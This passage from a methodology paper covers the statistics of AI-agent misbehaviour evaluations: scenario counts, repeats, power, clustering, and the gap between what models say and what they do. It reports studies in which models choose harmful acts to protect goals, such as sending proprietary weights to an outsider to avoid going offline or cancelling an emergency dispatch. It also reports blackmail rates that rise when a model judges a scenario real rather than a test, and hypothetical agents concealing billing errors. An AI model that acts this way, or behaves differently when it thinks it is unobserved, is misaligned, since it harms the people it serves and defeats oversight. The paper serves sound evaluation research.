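If new scenarios are so informative, a researcher might run each one only once. The objection is cost, since she has to build each new scenario before its first run. Let *c* be the building cost, *r* the cost per run and *T* the total budget. The budget pays for *k* = *T*/(*c* + *mr*) scenarios, and putting this into the variance formula gives:

variance = (*c* + *mr*) × (between + within/*m*) / *T*

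Multiplying out the brackets leaves two parts that depend on *m*. One is *mr* × between, which grows with each repeat because the money could have gone to new scenarios. The other is *c* × within/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best *m* = √[(building cost / run cost) × (within / between)]

The total budget has dropped out, so a researcher with more money should add scenarios and leave the number of repeats alone.

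For the simulated level, the formula gives √[(40/2) × (0.16/0.09)], or about 6 repeats. For the narrated level, where building a scenario costs $0.90 and each run costs $0.01, it gives about 13 repeats. A live scenario costs far more than a simulated one, but the ratio of building cost to run cost is also 20 to 1, so the best number of repeats is again about 6.

A researcher need not hit these numbers exactly. With $10,000 at the simulated level, the results are:

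| Repeats | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 192 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 125 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.047 |

Running 3 to 12 repeats per scenario keeps the standard error within about 5% of its minimum, so the original price list's five repeats for simulated scenarios and ten for narrated ones were close enough to the best number. At the live level, $10,000 covers only eight scenarios with five repeats each, which gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

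The best number of repeats depends more on the two variances than on small differences in price. If the rates had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.30, with the same average, the best number of simulated repeats would rise to 14. At 0.45, the agent would nearly always do the same thing in a given scenario, and two repeats would be enough.

A pilot study can supply the missing figures. Twenty simulated scenarios with five runs each would cost $1,000. The observed rates will vary more than the true ones, because five runs give only a rough rate for each scenario. In the accounting example, the variance of the observed rates would be about 0.09 + 0.16/5 = 0.122, so the researcher has to subtract the 0.032 that comes from the runs. With one run per scenario, she could not separate the variation between scenarios from the variation between runs.

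Restarting from a saved state cuts the price of a repeat to $0.50, which raises the best number of repeats to 12. That is too many if the agent's behaviour depends on the history that all the continuations share.

The formula also applies only to estimating an average. A developer who wants to know which situations need safeguards has to measure each one precisely. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a scenario with 30% silence and one with 50% requires about 90 runs of each, far more than the 6 per scenario that suit an average over scenarios.

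### Twenty runs of one scenario

Published studies often have too few scenarios for an average and too few repeats for a comparison. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch and colleagues based each of their frequency plots on one fixed scenario, which they ran 20 times with every model. A language model, GPT-5.5, then read each transcript and sorted it into an outcome category. The error bars are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that works better in small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

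[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In one plot, Claude Opus 4.6 showed the behaviour in 8 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13 of 20. The intervals are 22–61% and 43–82%. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it is better to calculate the chance of detecting one. If the true rates were 40% and 65%, a study with 20 runs per model would find a significant difference only a little more than a third of the time. For 80% power, the number of runs per model is:

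(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.25² ≈ 59

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on so few runs. They add that the error bars show how much a rate might change in another 20 runs and don't account for mistakes by the judge.

The error bars also don't show how results would differ in another scenario. Grok 4.3 produced the behaviour of interest in 3 of 20 runs in one scenario, 19 of 20 in another and none in a third. Each scenario tested for a different behaviour, so these figures do not measure how much a single value varies between scenarios, but no one could have predicted any of them from the others. Smaller changes to a scenario matter too. Claude Opus 4.5 never produced the behaviour of interest in the final version of one scenario, but it sometimes did in earlier versions in which a human character played a more active part.

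Even 59 runs per model would therefore establish only which model does worse in that one scenario. To compare models more widely, a researcher can run both on the same set of scenarios and analyse the difference in each. Miller gives the number of scenarios this requires:

scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (between-scenario variance of the difference + within-scenario variance of model A/*m* + within-scenario variance of model B/*m*) / (difference to detect)²

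Suppose two accounting agents both have the variances of the running example, and their rates across scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's example. The variance of the true difference is then 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Detecting a 25-point difference with 80% power takes about 52 scenarios and $2,288 if each agent runs each scenario once. With six runs per agent in each scenario, it takes about 18 scenarios and $1,152. Using a single scenario with 59 runs per agent costs only $276, but the result applies only to that scenario.

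With only five scenarios, the chance of detecting the 25-point difference stays below one half, no matter how many repeats the researcher runs. Similarly, in psychology experiments where every participant responds to the same items, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum, which can be low if the items are few or vary widely.

### Covering the range

A test can include many scenarios and still have poor coverage. For example, a hundred stories about overbilling may include no customer who was charged too little.

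A researcher can plan coverage by listing the features that might affect the agent's choice and combining them in a grid. For the overbilling case, these could be the sum ($60, $600 or $60,000), the client (a small company or a hospital), whether the owner has complained about cash, and whether the owner knows of the error. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 scenarios, which would cost $1,248 at the simulated level with six repeats each. Half of the scenarios include a complaint about cash, and the other features are balanced between the two halves, so every run helps to estimate the complaint's effect. Changing one feature at a time from the original $600 case would take only six scenarios, but it could not show whether the complaint matters only when the sum is large.

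Lynch and colleagues used such a grid in an experiment where models graded transcripts. They used the same 18 transcripts in every condition and varied what the models were told about the use of the grades, how strict the grading rules were and whether a model could decline to grade. Reversing the stated use of the grades cut Claude Opus 4.8's wrong grades from 74.4% to 3.3%. Differences between transcripts cannot explain that drop, because the transcripts were identical. The percentages are less certain, because each comes from only 90 gradings, five per transcript. If the transcripts varied as much as the accounting scenarios do, those 90 gradings would give only about as much information as 37 independent ones. All 18 transcripts also showed the same model refusing an instruction, and they covered only two subject areas.

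A grid gives every combination equal weight, but some combinations are more common than others in real work. Suppose the agent fails to report 30% of small errors and 70% of large ones. A study with equal numbers of each would find an overall rate of 50%. If nine out of ten real errors are small, the firm's actual rate will be 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. The researcher can apply these weights afterwards if she has some record of how often each kind of error occurs and has tested enough of the common ones.

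### Near-duplicate scenarios

The cheapest way to get many scenarios is to ask a language model for them. It may well return one story 200 times, with the design firm turned into an architect's office and the client renamed. Suppose a researcher has 200 such scenarios that really belong to 20 families of ten. Of the between-scenario variance of 0.09, let 0.07 lie between families and 0.02 between members of the same family. With one run each, the variance is:

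0.07/20 + 0.02/200 + 0.16/200 = 0.0044

The standard error is then 0.066, nearly twice the 0.035 she would report if she treated the scenarios as independent. Her 200 runs give only as much precision as 57 independent runs.

Miller found similar losses in real tests. MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the versions of each problem as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. In DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the same adjustment tripled the standard error. The adjusted figure is called a *clustered standard error*, and it accounts for how closely results within a group move together. A group can count as anything from one observation, if its results are identical, to its full number of questions,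 if they are unrelated.

The researcher has to know which scenarios belong together, and their wording can mislead her. Two stories can pose the same choice without sharing a sentence, and adding a single clause, such as "the client has already asked about the bill", can change the choice completely. It is safer to record the plot or prompt each scenario came from and group the results by that.

Real situations are a more varied starting point. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built narrated choices from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, with 600 each about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. They wrote five multiple-choice questions for each request and worded each question five ways, which makes 75,000 queries per model but still only 3,000 separate situations. The wordings behaved more like repeats than like new scenarios, because the share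 of answers favouring each value varied by only about 2.5% of its size between wordings.

The set is broad, but it has gaps. The team used language models to discard posts that were too straightforward, and two models wrote all the answer options. The posts come from people asking what they should do, so even 3,000 of them may include no case of an agent finding an error in its employer's accounts. Huang and colleagues set the temperature at or near zero, so a model's slight preference for an answer usually counts the same as a strong one.

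### Scenarios tuned to one model

Even varied scenarios can give a lopsided picture, because researchers often revise them until a particular model does something interesting, which inflates that model's failure rate. Lynch and colleagues worked on one of their scenarios mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and on another mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that the results include details that suit those models, and that another model's low rate may mean only that nobody found the version in which it fails.

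A researcher comparing three accounting agents could spend the same effort developing scenarios against each one, then run all three agents on the combined set. She should also report the results separately for the scenarios developed against each agent. If every agent does worst on the scenarios developed against it, the overall ranking depends heavily on how many of each agent's scenarios are in the set.

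Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer's models. These would allow fair comparisons but would be less useful for checking whether a finding generalises, since a second laboratory that ran the same 20 scenarios would have results affected by the same peculiarities. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that psychologists repeating an experiment use new materials as well as new participants, and often more of them than the original study had. For the overbilling case, a second laboratory would write its own billing errors from the same grid of features, and keep a few of the original scenarios to check that its simulation works the same way.

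## How well narrated choices predict enacted ones

Even a well-chosen set of scenarios only measures what the agent does in the test. If the test consists of narrated choices, the researcher also needs to know how far the agent's answers depart from its actions. The researcher can measure this directly by running each scenario in both narrated and enacted form and comparing the results pair by pair, because an average difference hides several kinds of disagreement that cause different problems.

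### Four kinds of gap

Suppose the accounting agent meets three versions of the overbilling case, with sums of $60, $600 and $60,000. In narrated trials, it chooses to stay silent 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, respectively. The last four columns of the table show different ways it might behave when it has to act.

| Sum overbilled | Narrated | Constant shift | Change of scale | Change of order | No transfer |
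|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 5% | 25% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| $600 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $60,000 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 25% | 30% |

The figure for the $600 invoice rises from 10% to 30% in every column, so a researcher who ran only that scenario at both levels would find the same 20-point gap and could not tell the columns apart.

If narrated and enacted rates differ by a constant shift, the narrated version gives the wrong rate but still ranks scenarios correctly. It also ranks models correctly if they all shift by the same amount. A change of scale distorts both the rate and the size of any difference between scenarios. Going from $60 to $60,000 raises the rate of silence by 15 points in the narrated version and 45 in the enacted one, so a developer who used only the narrated version would rank the scenarios correctly but underestimate how much the sum matters.

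If the scenarios rank differently in narrated and enacted choices, the narrated answers mislead anyone deciding where to add safeguards. In the table, they suggest that the agent is most likely to stay silent when the sum is largest, but that is where it is least likely to do so. The average enacted rate is about 32%, the same as with the constant shift. If nothing transfers, the narrated answers don't help predict rates, differences or rankings, and either of two models could have the higher enacted rate.

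A large drop from narrated to enacted rates also makes it harder to establish whether a model ever takes an action, because a small enacted study may miss an action that the model often chooses in words.

Percentages are an awkward scale for describing shifts, since a rate of 95% cannot rise by 20 points. Statisticians often use *log-odds* instead:

log-odds = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Moving from 10% to 30% adds 1.35 to the log-odds. Adding the same amount to the other two narrated rates would take 5% to about 17% and 20% to about 49%. A constant gap in log-odds therefore looks roughly like multiplication in percentages, so a researcher who reports a "constant" gap has to say which scale she means.

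### From a single letter to a mailbox

Jaipersaud and Creager made a series of such comparisons with one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. In the compact version, the model read a few lines and answered with one letter. For 94 of the conflicts, they also wrote a fictional situation that explained the threat and how the harmful act would avert it, and again asked for a one-letter answer.

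The added story pushed the answers towards refusal. In log-odds of choosing harm, the fitted line was:

answer with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × compact answer

The slope is so close to 1 that the shift was nearly constant, but it was very large. Where the compact answer was evenly split, the line gives odds of about 1,900 to 1 against harm once the story is added. The compact answer would have to favour harm by about 940 to 1 for the answer with the story to be evenly split. The compact answers are therefore very poor estimates of the rate of harm when the story is included.

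The order matched better, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order. If both sets of answers roughly follow a bell curve, the compact version correctly identifies the riskier of two randomly chosen conflicts about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

Jaipersaud and Creager then used the same 94 conflicts but changed how the model had to respond. The model described its next step in a sentence, issued that step as a tool call, or worked in a mailbox of eight messages. In the first of three mailbox versions, the messages were already open and a note named the harmful act as the only way to save the goal. The second left out the note, and the third also left the messages unopened. A run counted as resolved if the model ended by choosing the harm or clearly refusing it.

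| Form of the conflict | Harmful, all runs | Resolved | Harmful, resolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, one-letter answer | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Story, free text | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Story, tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox, harmful act named | 45.3% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| Mailbox, messages open | 25.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 2.8% | 15.8% | 17.6% |

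The rates of harm rise over the first three rows and then fall, so more realism does not always produce more harm. The gap between two levels that are cheap to test is a poor guide to the gap between either of them and a more expensive one.

The last two columns help explain the changes. Asking for a tool call instead of a sentence barely affected how often the model resolved the conflict, but it greatly increased the share of harmful resolutions. Presenting the messages unopened reduced both figures. In 25 of the 94 conflicts, none of the 20 runs with unopened messages reached a resolution, so there was no enacted choice to compare with the narrated answer.

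The harmful share of resolved runs fell by 26 points between the last two mailbox versions, but the size of that fall is also uncertain. The 95% interval is 18 to 28 points if the 94 conflicts are the only ones of interest. When Jaipersaud and Creager treated the goals and harms as samples from a wider range, the interval ran from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 1. The labels add further uncertainty. A language model labelled the runs, and when one of the researchers relabelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the model's labels, the two agreed on 25. They agreed on only 6 of 10 in the version with open messages and no note, partly because the model had counted polite requests as threats.

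Jaipersaud and Creager do not report a correlation between the compact answers and the mailbox results, and one would be hard to interpret. A rate of 2.8% over 1,880 runs is about 53 harmful runs, so at least 41 of the conflicts had none. With so many rates tied at zero, even a strong underlying relationship could produce a weak correlation.

### How the options are worded

The results for one conflict varied erratically between versions of the test. The model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending its company's proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. It gave the harmful answer a probability of 84% in the compact version and below 0.1% once the story was added. Yet when it answered in free text or with a tool call, it chose the harmful act in ten out of ten responses. In the mailbox, it did so in 10 of 20 runs, then 7, then 1, as it had to work out more for itself.

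The wording may explain much of the jump from almost never to always. The one-letter question described the act as a transfer to an "unauthorized outside party". In free text, the model could write that it would send the "checkpoint bundle" to the accreditation panel. The story stated that no outside reviewer had permission to receive the bundle, so the facts were the same, but the model no longer had to pick an option that described the recipient as unauthorized.

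The accounting test could have the same problem. If the narrated option reads "conceal the double charge from the client", the agent may reject it nearly every time, but in the mailbox it can conceal the charge just by sending the usual monthly statement. A researcher can write the narrated options in the neutral words the agent would use for its own action, and run some scenarios with both wordings to see how much the neutral wording narrows the gap between narrated and enacted choices.

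The results also depend on which answers a model may give. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model, once from abstract questions and once from written dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions and the researchers discarded those answers. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation for many models to zero or below, because few decisive choices remained for ranking the values.

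With only 16 values, each of these correlations is imprecise. If the values are treated as a sample, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.6, and 0.7 with anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared across many models. Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This seldom helped, and it made the Claude models less consistent.

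Neither half of that comparison involved any action, but it shows that a researcher can create or remove a gap by changing the permitted answers. For example, an accounting agent with a mailbox can write to the owner and wait for instructions. If the narrated version offers only "report" and "stay silent", part of any difference between the two versions will come from the missing third option.

### Choosing in one conversation and acting in another

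In a separate experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager found almost perfect agreement between choice and action. They wrote either a harmful answer or a refusal into the conversation as if the model had given it, then told the model to act by calling one of two tools. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 cases after a harmful answer and in 71 of 2,520 after a refusal. However, the model could still see the answer, and the two tools matched the two options exactly. The agreement is evidence that the model follows through on an answer it can see, but a real accounting agent will not have answered a question about overbilling just before it opens the invoice.

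In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' stated preferences separately from their behavior. They asked five leading models about 72 entities that a person might donate to (the paper does not name these entities). Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, picking the entity it judged to have the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two entities should receive the money.

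The models' advice followed their preferences closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved entities they rated poorly.

Both questions ask the model to name one of two entities, so a high correlation is not surprising. How much this correlation proves depends on how the model is used. If a model only advises people, the advice is its behaviour, and the remaining doubt is whether it would treat a real user the same way. If it can send the money itself, the advice is a narrated choice and the transfer is the enacted one.

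The link weakened when the entity stood to gain from the model's work. The user now promised to donate a prize to the entity if the model correctly answered a question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 on the larger of two question sets. A third tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, though this result passed the planned significance test only on the smaller set. The other two models showed no clear relationship.

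Even the model with a correlation of 0.64 showed a very small effect. Its accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions removes so much noise that a tiny difference can produce a strong correlation. Reporting the correlation alone would suggest that the model's preferences substantially affected its work.

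### What the agentic test could have detected

Slama and colleagues made a similar promise before harder tasks, which the models attempted with tools. To save computation, they used only the five entities each model liked most and the five it liked least. For each entity, every model attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a set of general assistant problems, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Each task was run five times per entity, for a total of 2,650 GAIA runs and 800 Cybench runs per model. No model did significantly better for the entities it preferred.

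For *n* runs in each group and a success rate near *p*, the smallest difference that such a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If success rates were between 50% and 80%, the 1,325 GAIA runs in each group would have been enough to detect a difference of about 4 to 5 percentage points, and the 400 Cybench runs a difference of about 8 to 10. These estimates assume that every run is independent. Using the same tasks for both groups makes the comparison more precise than the estimates imply, but having only five entities in each group could make it less precise.

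The agentic part of Slama and colleagues' study, which they describe as underpowered, would almost certainly have missed a difference as small as the 0.6 points on BoolQ. If models succeeded at the task 80% of the time, detecting that difference would take about 70,000 runs per group. At the price list's $2 per simulated run, the two groups would cost about $280,000 for each model. The results are evidence against large effects of preference on effort, but they don't rule out small ones.

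### A null result from a large, moderately realistic study

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives a firmer negative answer. Zhou and Ackerman first ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences. They then told the models they were in a writing competition and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each comparison paired two attempts at the same task by the same model, one for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

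Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%). It would win half the time if preferences had no effect, so an average advantage of more than about four percentage points is unlikely.

Those figures are informative only if the judges can tell good work from bad and the models don't already write as well as they can. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the instructions. Entries written with the plea won 76.8% of comparisons. The improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the preferred outcomes produced a significant improvement in none. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%.

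Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. Larger differences in preference did not lead to larger advantages, and the models did no better work when promised that a thousand lives would be saved than in a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

The study is moderately realistic. The models did the writing and the judges compared it, but no sponsor existed. The study's size makes its null result informative. Its 8,400 pairs gave an interval of about 2.5 points on either side, which is what 1,600 independent comparisons would give. The pairs counted for fewer than their number because results varied between models, tasks and kinds of outcome, and because ties dropped out. At the accounting example's prices, $10,000 buys at most 40 live trials. These would give an interval of at least 15 points on either side,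 too wide to distinguish no effect from a large one. Running 1,600 live trials, five per scenario, would cost $400,000.

Even a precise null result can mislead if a more realistic test would have produced an effect. A model that realizes the sponsor is fictional has no reason to work harder for what the sponsor promises. However, tying the prize to a harmful cause lowered the win rate to 40.5%, so the models did respond to at least some described consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, and a learned reaction to harmful text could explain the drop even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real.

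The null result is also more precise for the average than for any single model. Each combination of model and task had 300 comparisons, and after correction for testing 28 combinations, the interval extends about 9 points on either side. One model's preferences about outcomes could therefore have a moderate effect on its essays without being detected.

### Which cheap questions predict best

A test that poses the same kind of conflict seems to predict a model's choices better than a general question about values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the good of the group, such as sharing a limited resource. They also gave the models 15 standard tests from behavioural economics, which measure concerns such as fairness and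 the environment. Preferences estimated from these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a statistical model fitted to their choices in one game did help predict their choices in the others.

The games were simulated too, so their advantage over the tests did not come from real consequences. The games resembled each other more than they resembled the tests, since in each game several motives competed and the result depended on another player. For the accounting agent, this suggests that a simple simulation with a small ledger would be a better test than a set of questions about fairness.

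Asking a model to describe its own priorities is even less promising. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models make medical diagnoses and inferred from those decisions how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. All the models had difficulty describing the weights their decisions implied. Similarly, psychologists find that a person's intention to do a particular thing is a better predictor of that behavior than their general traits are. A researcher should expect to learn less from asking the accounting agent how much it values honesty than from showing it the invoice.

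Even among narrated choices, prediction is far from complete. Jaipersaud and Creager asked Qwen which goals were worse to lose and which harms were worse to commit, without ever pairing a goal with a harm. A simple sum of the two scores explained about 56% of the variation in Qwen's compact answers to conflicts that were not used to fit it. This is a strong result for so simple a formula, but much of the variation remained unexplained even though Qwen did not have to act on its answers.

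### Test recognition as a cause of the gap

Evaluation awareness can produce a fidelity gap by itself. If a model recognises a share *s* of the trials as tests, and recognition is the only thing that changes its behaviour, then:

gap = *s* × (rate when it does not recognise the test − rate when it does)

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed about 49 percentage points more often in runs it judged to be real than in runs it judged to be tests. If recognition caused that whole difference, a test it recognised half the time would understate its rate of blackmail by about 24 points. The model sorted the runs itself, so recognition may not have caused the whole difference, and the understatement might be much smaller.

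A more reliable method is to change the clues that the scenario is a test while keeping the conflict the same. Suppose the agent recognises the accounting test in 40% of runs when the ledger has only twelve entries, but almost never when the ledger is full. It stays silent about the $600 in 30% of runs with the full ledger and 20% with the short one. Recognition then accounts for the 10-point gap, and the agent must be staying silent in about 5% of the runs where it recognises the test, since 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

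This calculation assumes that the length of the ledger affects honesty only through recognition. A short ledger also makes the double billing easier to find, so the researcher should compare only runs in which the agent found it. She also needs to measure recognition accurately. If she counted only the runs in which the agent voiced suspicion, she might record 20% instead of 40%. She would then conclude that recognition lowers silence by 50 points, which is impossible when the silence rate started at 30%.

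Recognition of the test explains less of Jaipersaud and Creager's results than one might expect. All three mailbox versions told the model that the organisation was fictional and the consequences synthetic, so this notice cannot explain the fall from 45% to 3% across those versions. It may have contributed to the earlier fall from 74% to 45%, because the one-turn stories carried no such notice. However, the tool-call version produced the highest rate of harm in the series even though its prompt strongly hinted at a test by stating what would count as a "target-harm attempt". The model tested, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is modest by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might have interpreted that rule differently.

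Greater realism shifted models' behavior in different directions in Ahlqvist and colleagues' simulations. If a researcher uses one model to estimate a correction for models recognizing that they are being tested, applying it to another model could make that model's results less accurate.

### Pairs that include real consequences

None of these comparisons includes a live enactment. Jaipersaud and Creager's most realistic level is a simulated mailbox, Slama and colleagues' donations never took place, and Zhou and Ackerman's sponsor funded nothing. The comparisons are informative about what happens when a model has to write, use tools or find the facts for itself, but not about how its behaviour changes when a client's money is at stake. Andon Labs runs both a simulated vending business and real machines, so it could test this by giving an agent the same refund dispute in each.

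The design firm could produce such pairs by matching each real billing error with simulated runs that use a copy of its books. The real case and the simulations would then contain the same invoice and the same complaint about cash, so a difference between them would be harder to attribute to the materials.

The live half limits what the researcher can learn. With $10,000, she can afford eight live scenarios with five runs each, and running the copies five times adds only $80. Suppose the within-scenario variance is 0.16 at both levels and the true gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average gap is:

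√[(0.16/5 + 0.16/5 + 0.15²)/8] ≈ 0.10

With only eight differences, the 95% interval extends about 25 points on either side of the average. If the true gap were 20 points, the interval would often include zero. The same $10,000 would pay for 196 pairs of narrated and simulated scenarios, which under the same assumptions would measure the gap between narrated and simulated choices to within about 4 points.

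Eight pairs are also too few to show reliably whether the agent shifts by a constant amount or changes the order of the scenarios. Each live rate comes from five runs, so two scenarios with true rates of 30% and 50% would tie or appear in the wrong order about a third of the time. The researcher could therefore see the order change between the two levels even if the agent's real tendencies had not changed.

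## Deciding between a large narrated study and a small realistic one

With $10,000, a researcher could buy 10,000 narrated scenarios, 200 simulated ones or eight live ones, and either extreme is open to a reasonable objection. An agent that reads a paragraph about double billing is answering a question about honesty, whereas an agent closing the March books is trying to finish a job. If different things influence its behavior in the two situations, 10,000 answers will give a precise estimate of the wrong thing. Eight live cases are more realistic but too few for a precise estimate, and the firms that agree to let an agent work on their accounts are unlikely to be typical. A dramatic transcript in which the agent conceals $600 is little evidence of how often agents do so, especially if someone selected it because it was dramatic.

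Neither objection alone decides between the two designs. A difference between narrated and realistic results that hardly matters in a $500 study can ruin a $10,000 one, and some quantities can still be estimated when that difference would make a rate useless.

### The break-even gap

For a rate, the better study is the one with the smaller mean squared error. With the variances from the running example, a narrated scenario with ten repeats has a variance of 0.09 + 0.16/10 = 0.106, and a simulated scenario with five repeats has a variance of 0.09 + 0.16/5 = 0.122. The narrated study is more accurate if:

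(narrated systematic error)² + 0.106/narrated scenarios < (simulated systematic error)² + 0.122/simulated scenarios

Suppose for now that the simulation matches real work exactly. Its systematic error is then zero, and that of the narrated study is the fidelity gap between the two. With $10,000, the narrated study wins if:

gap < √(0.122/200 − 0.106/10,000) ≈ 0.024

The narrated answers therefore have to be within 2.4 percentage points of the simulated rate. With only $500, the choice is between 500 narrated scenarios and 10 simulated ones, and the limit rises to √(0.122/10 − 0.106/500), or about 11 points. Because a narrated scenario costs $1 and a simulated one $50, the limit for any budget is:

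break-even gap = √[(50 × 0.122 − 1 × 0.106)/budget] ≈ √(6/budget)

A larger budget favours the realistic study because money reduces sampling variance but leaves the gap alone. At $500, the narrated study already has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so further spending can hardly improve it. The simulated study has a standard error of 11 points, nearly all of which more money can remove. Turning the formula round gives the budget at which the two studies are equally accurate:

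| Fidelity gap | Break-even budget | Simulated scenarios at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $150 | 3 |
| 10 points | $600 | 12 |
| 5 points | $2,400 | 48 |
| 2 points | $15,000 | 300 |
| 1 point | $60,000 | 1,200 |

These budgets assume that the simulation software already exists. If the researcher had to spend half of her $10,000 on writing the mailbox and ledger, she could afford only 100 simulated scenarios, and the limit would rise from 2.4 to 3.5 points.

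Some of the gaps measured in models are far above these limits. In Jaipersaud and Creager's tests of one model, the rate of harm in free-text answers was 2.5, 22 and 45 points higher than in the three mailbox versions. A $10,000 narrated study would be about as accurate as a simulation like the first version and much less accurate than simulations like the other two.

An unknown gap adds error even if it could go either way. If a researcher thinks the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between −20 and +20 points, its average square is 0.2²/3 = 0.013, the same as for a gap of exactly 11.5 points. The simulated study is then more accurate on average for any budget above $450.

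The simulation will rarely match real work exactly. If its rate is 5 points off, the narrated study is more accurate at $10,000 when its own error is below √(0.05² + 0.0006), or about 5.6 points. The sampling variances matter little at that budget, so the better study is the one closer to real work. We can't tell which one that is from the fidelity gap. For example, if the true rate is 30%, a narrated rate of 25% and a simulated rate of 35% are 10 points apart but equally wrong.

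The same calculation applies to choosing between simulated and live scenarios. Eight live scenarios have a variance of 0.122/8 = 0.015. Even if the live scenarios match real work exactly, 200 simulated ones give a more accurate rate unless the simulation is off by more than about 12 points. With a budget of $100,000, that limit falls to about 4 points.

### Millions of answers worth a few hundred

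Survey statisticians face a similar choice between huge samples of volunteers and small random ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a survey average is the product of three factors:

error = *ρ* × √[(1 − *f*)/*f*] × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the data were collected.

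Meng estimated from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election that *ρ* was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, so the survey slightly under-represented his voters. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, that tiny correlation would cause an error of 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Yet the usual 95% interval around the larger sample's result would extend less than 0.1 points in either direction, far less than the actual error.

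By the same calculation, 10,000 narrated scenarios with a 10-point gap are worth 12 simulated ones. The researcher could not tell this from the 100,000 narrated answers. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about its own *ρ*, because everyone in it has responded. Similarly, a narrated study contains no enacted choices to compare with its answers.

Earlier errors can be a rough guide to current ones. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a *ρ* of −0.0030 for Trump in the 2024 election after adjusting for turnout, compared with Meng's unrounded −0.0045 for 2016. The bias had returned, but a pollster who used the 2016 value to correct for it would have overcorrected by half, other things being equal. A researcher who uses the fidelity gap measured on last year's model to correct results from a new one takes a similar risk.

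Meng's formula applies to narrated choices only by analogy. It describes errors caused by who is in the data and assumes that the recorded answers are true. *Big data, big problems* (2021) raises this limitation for surveys, where people may also misremember or misreport. In a narrated study, the main worry is that the agent may say it would report the error and then not do so. The squared gap between what agents say and what they do behaves like Meng's squared bias, but *ρ* does not measure that gap.

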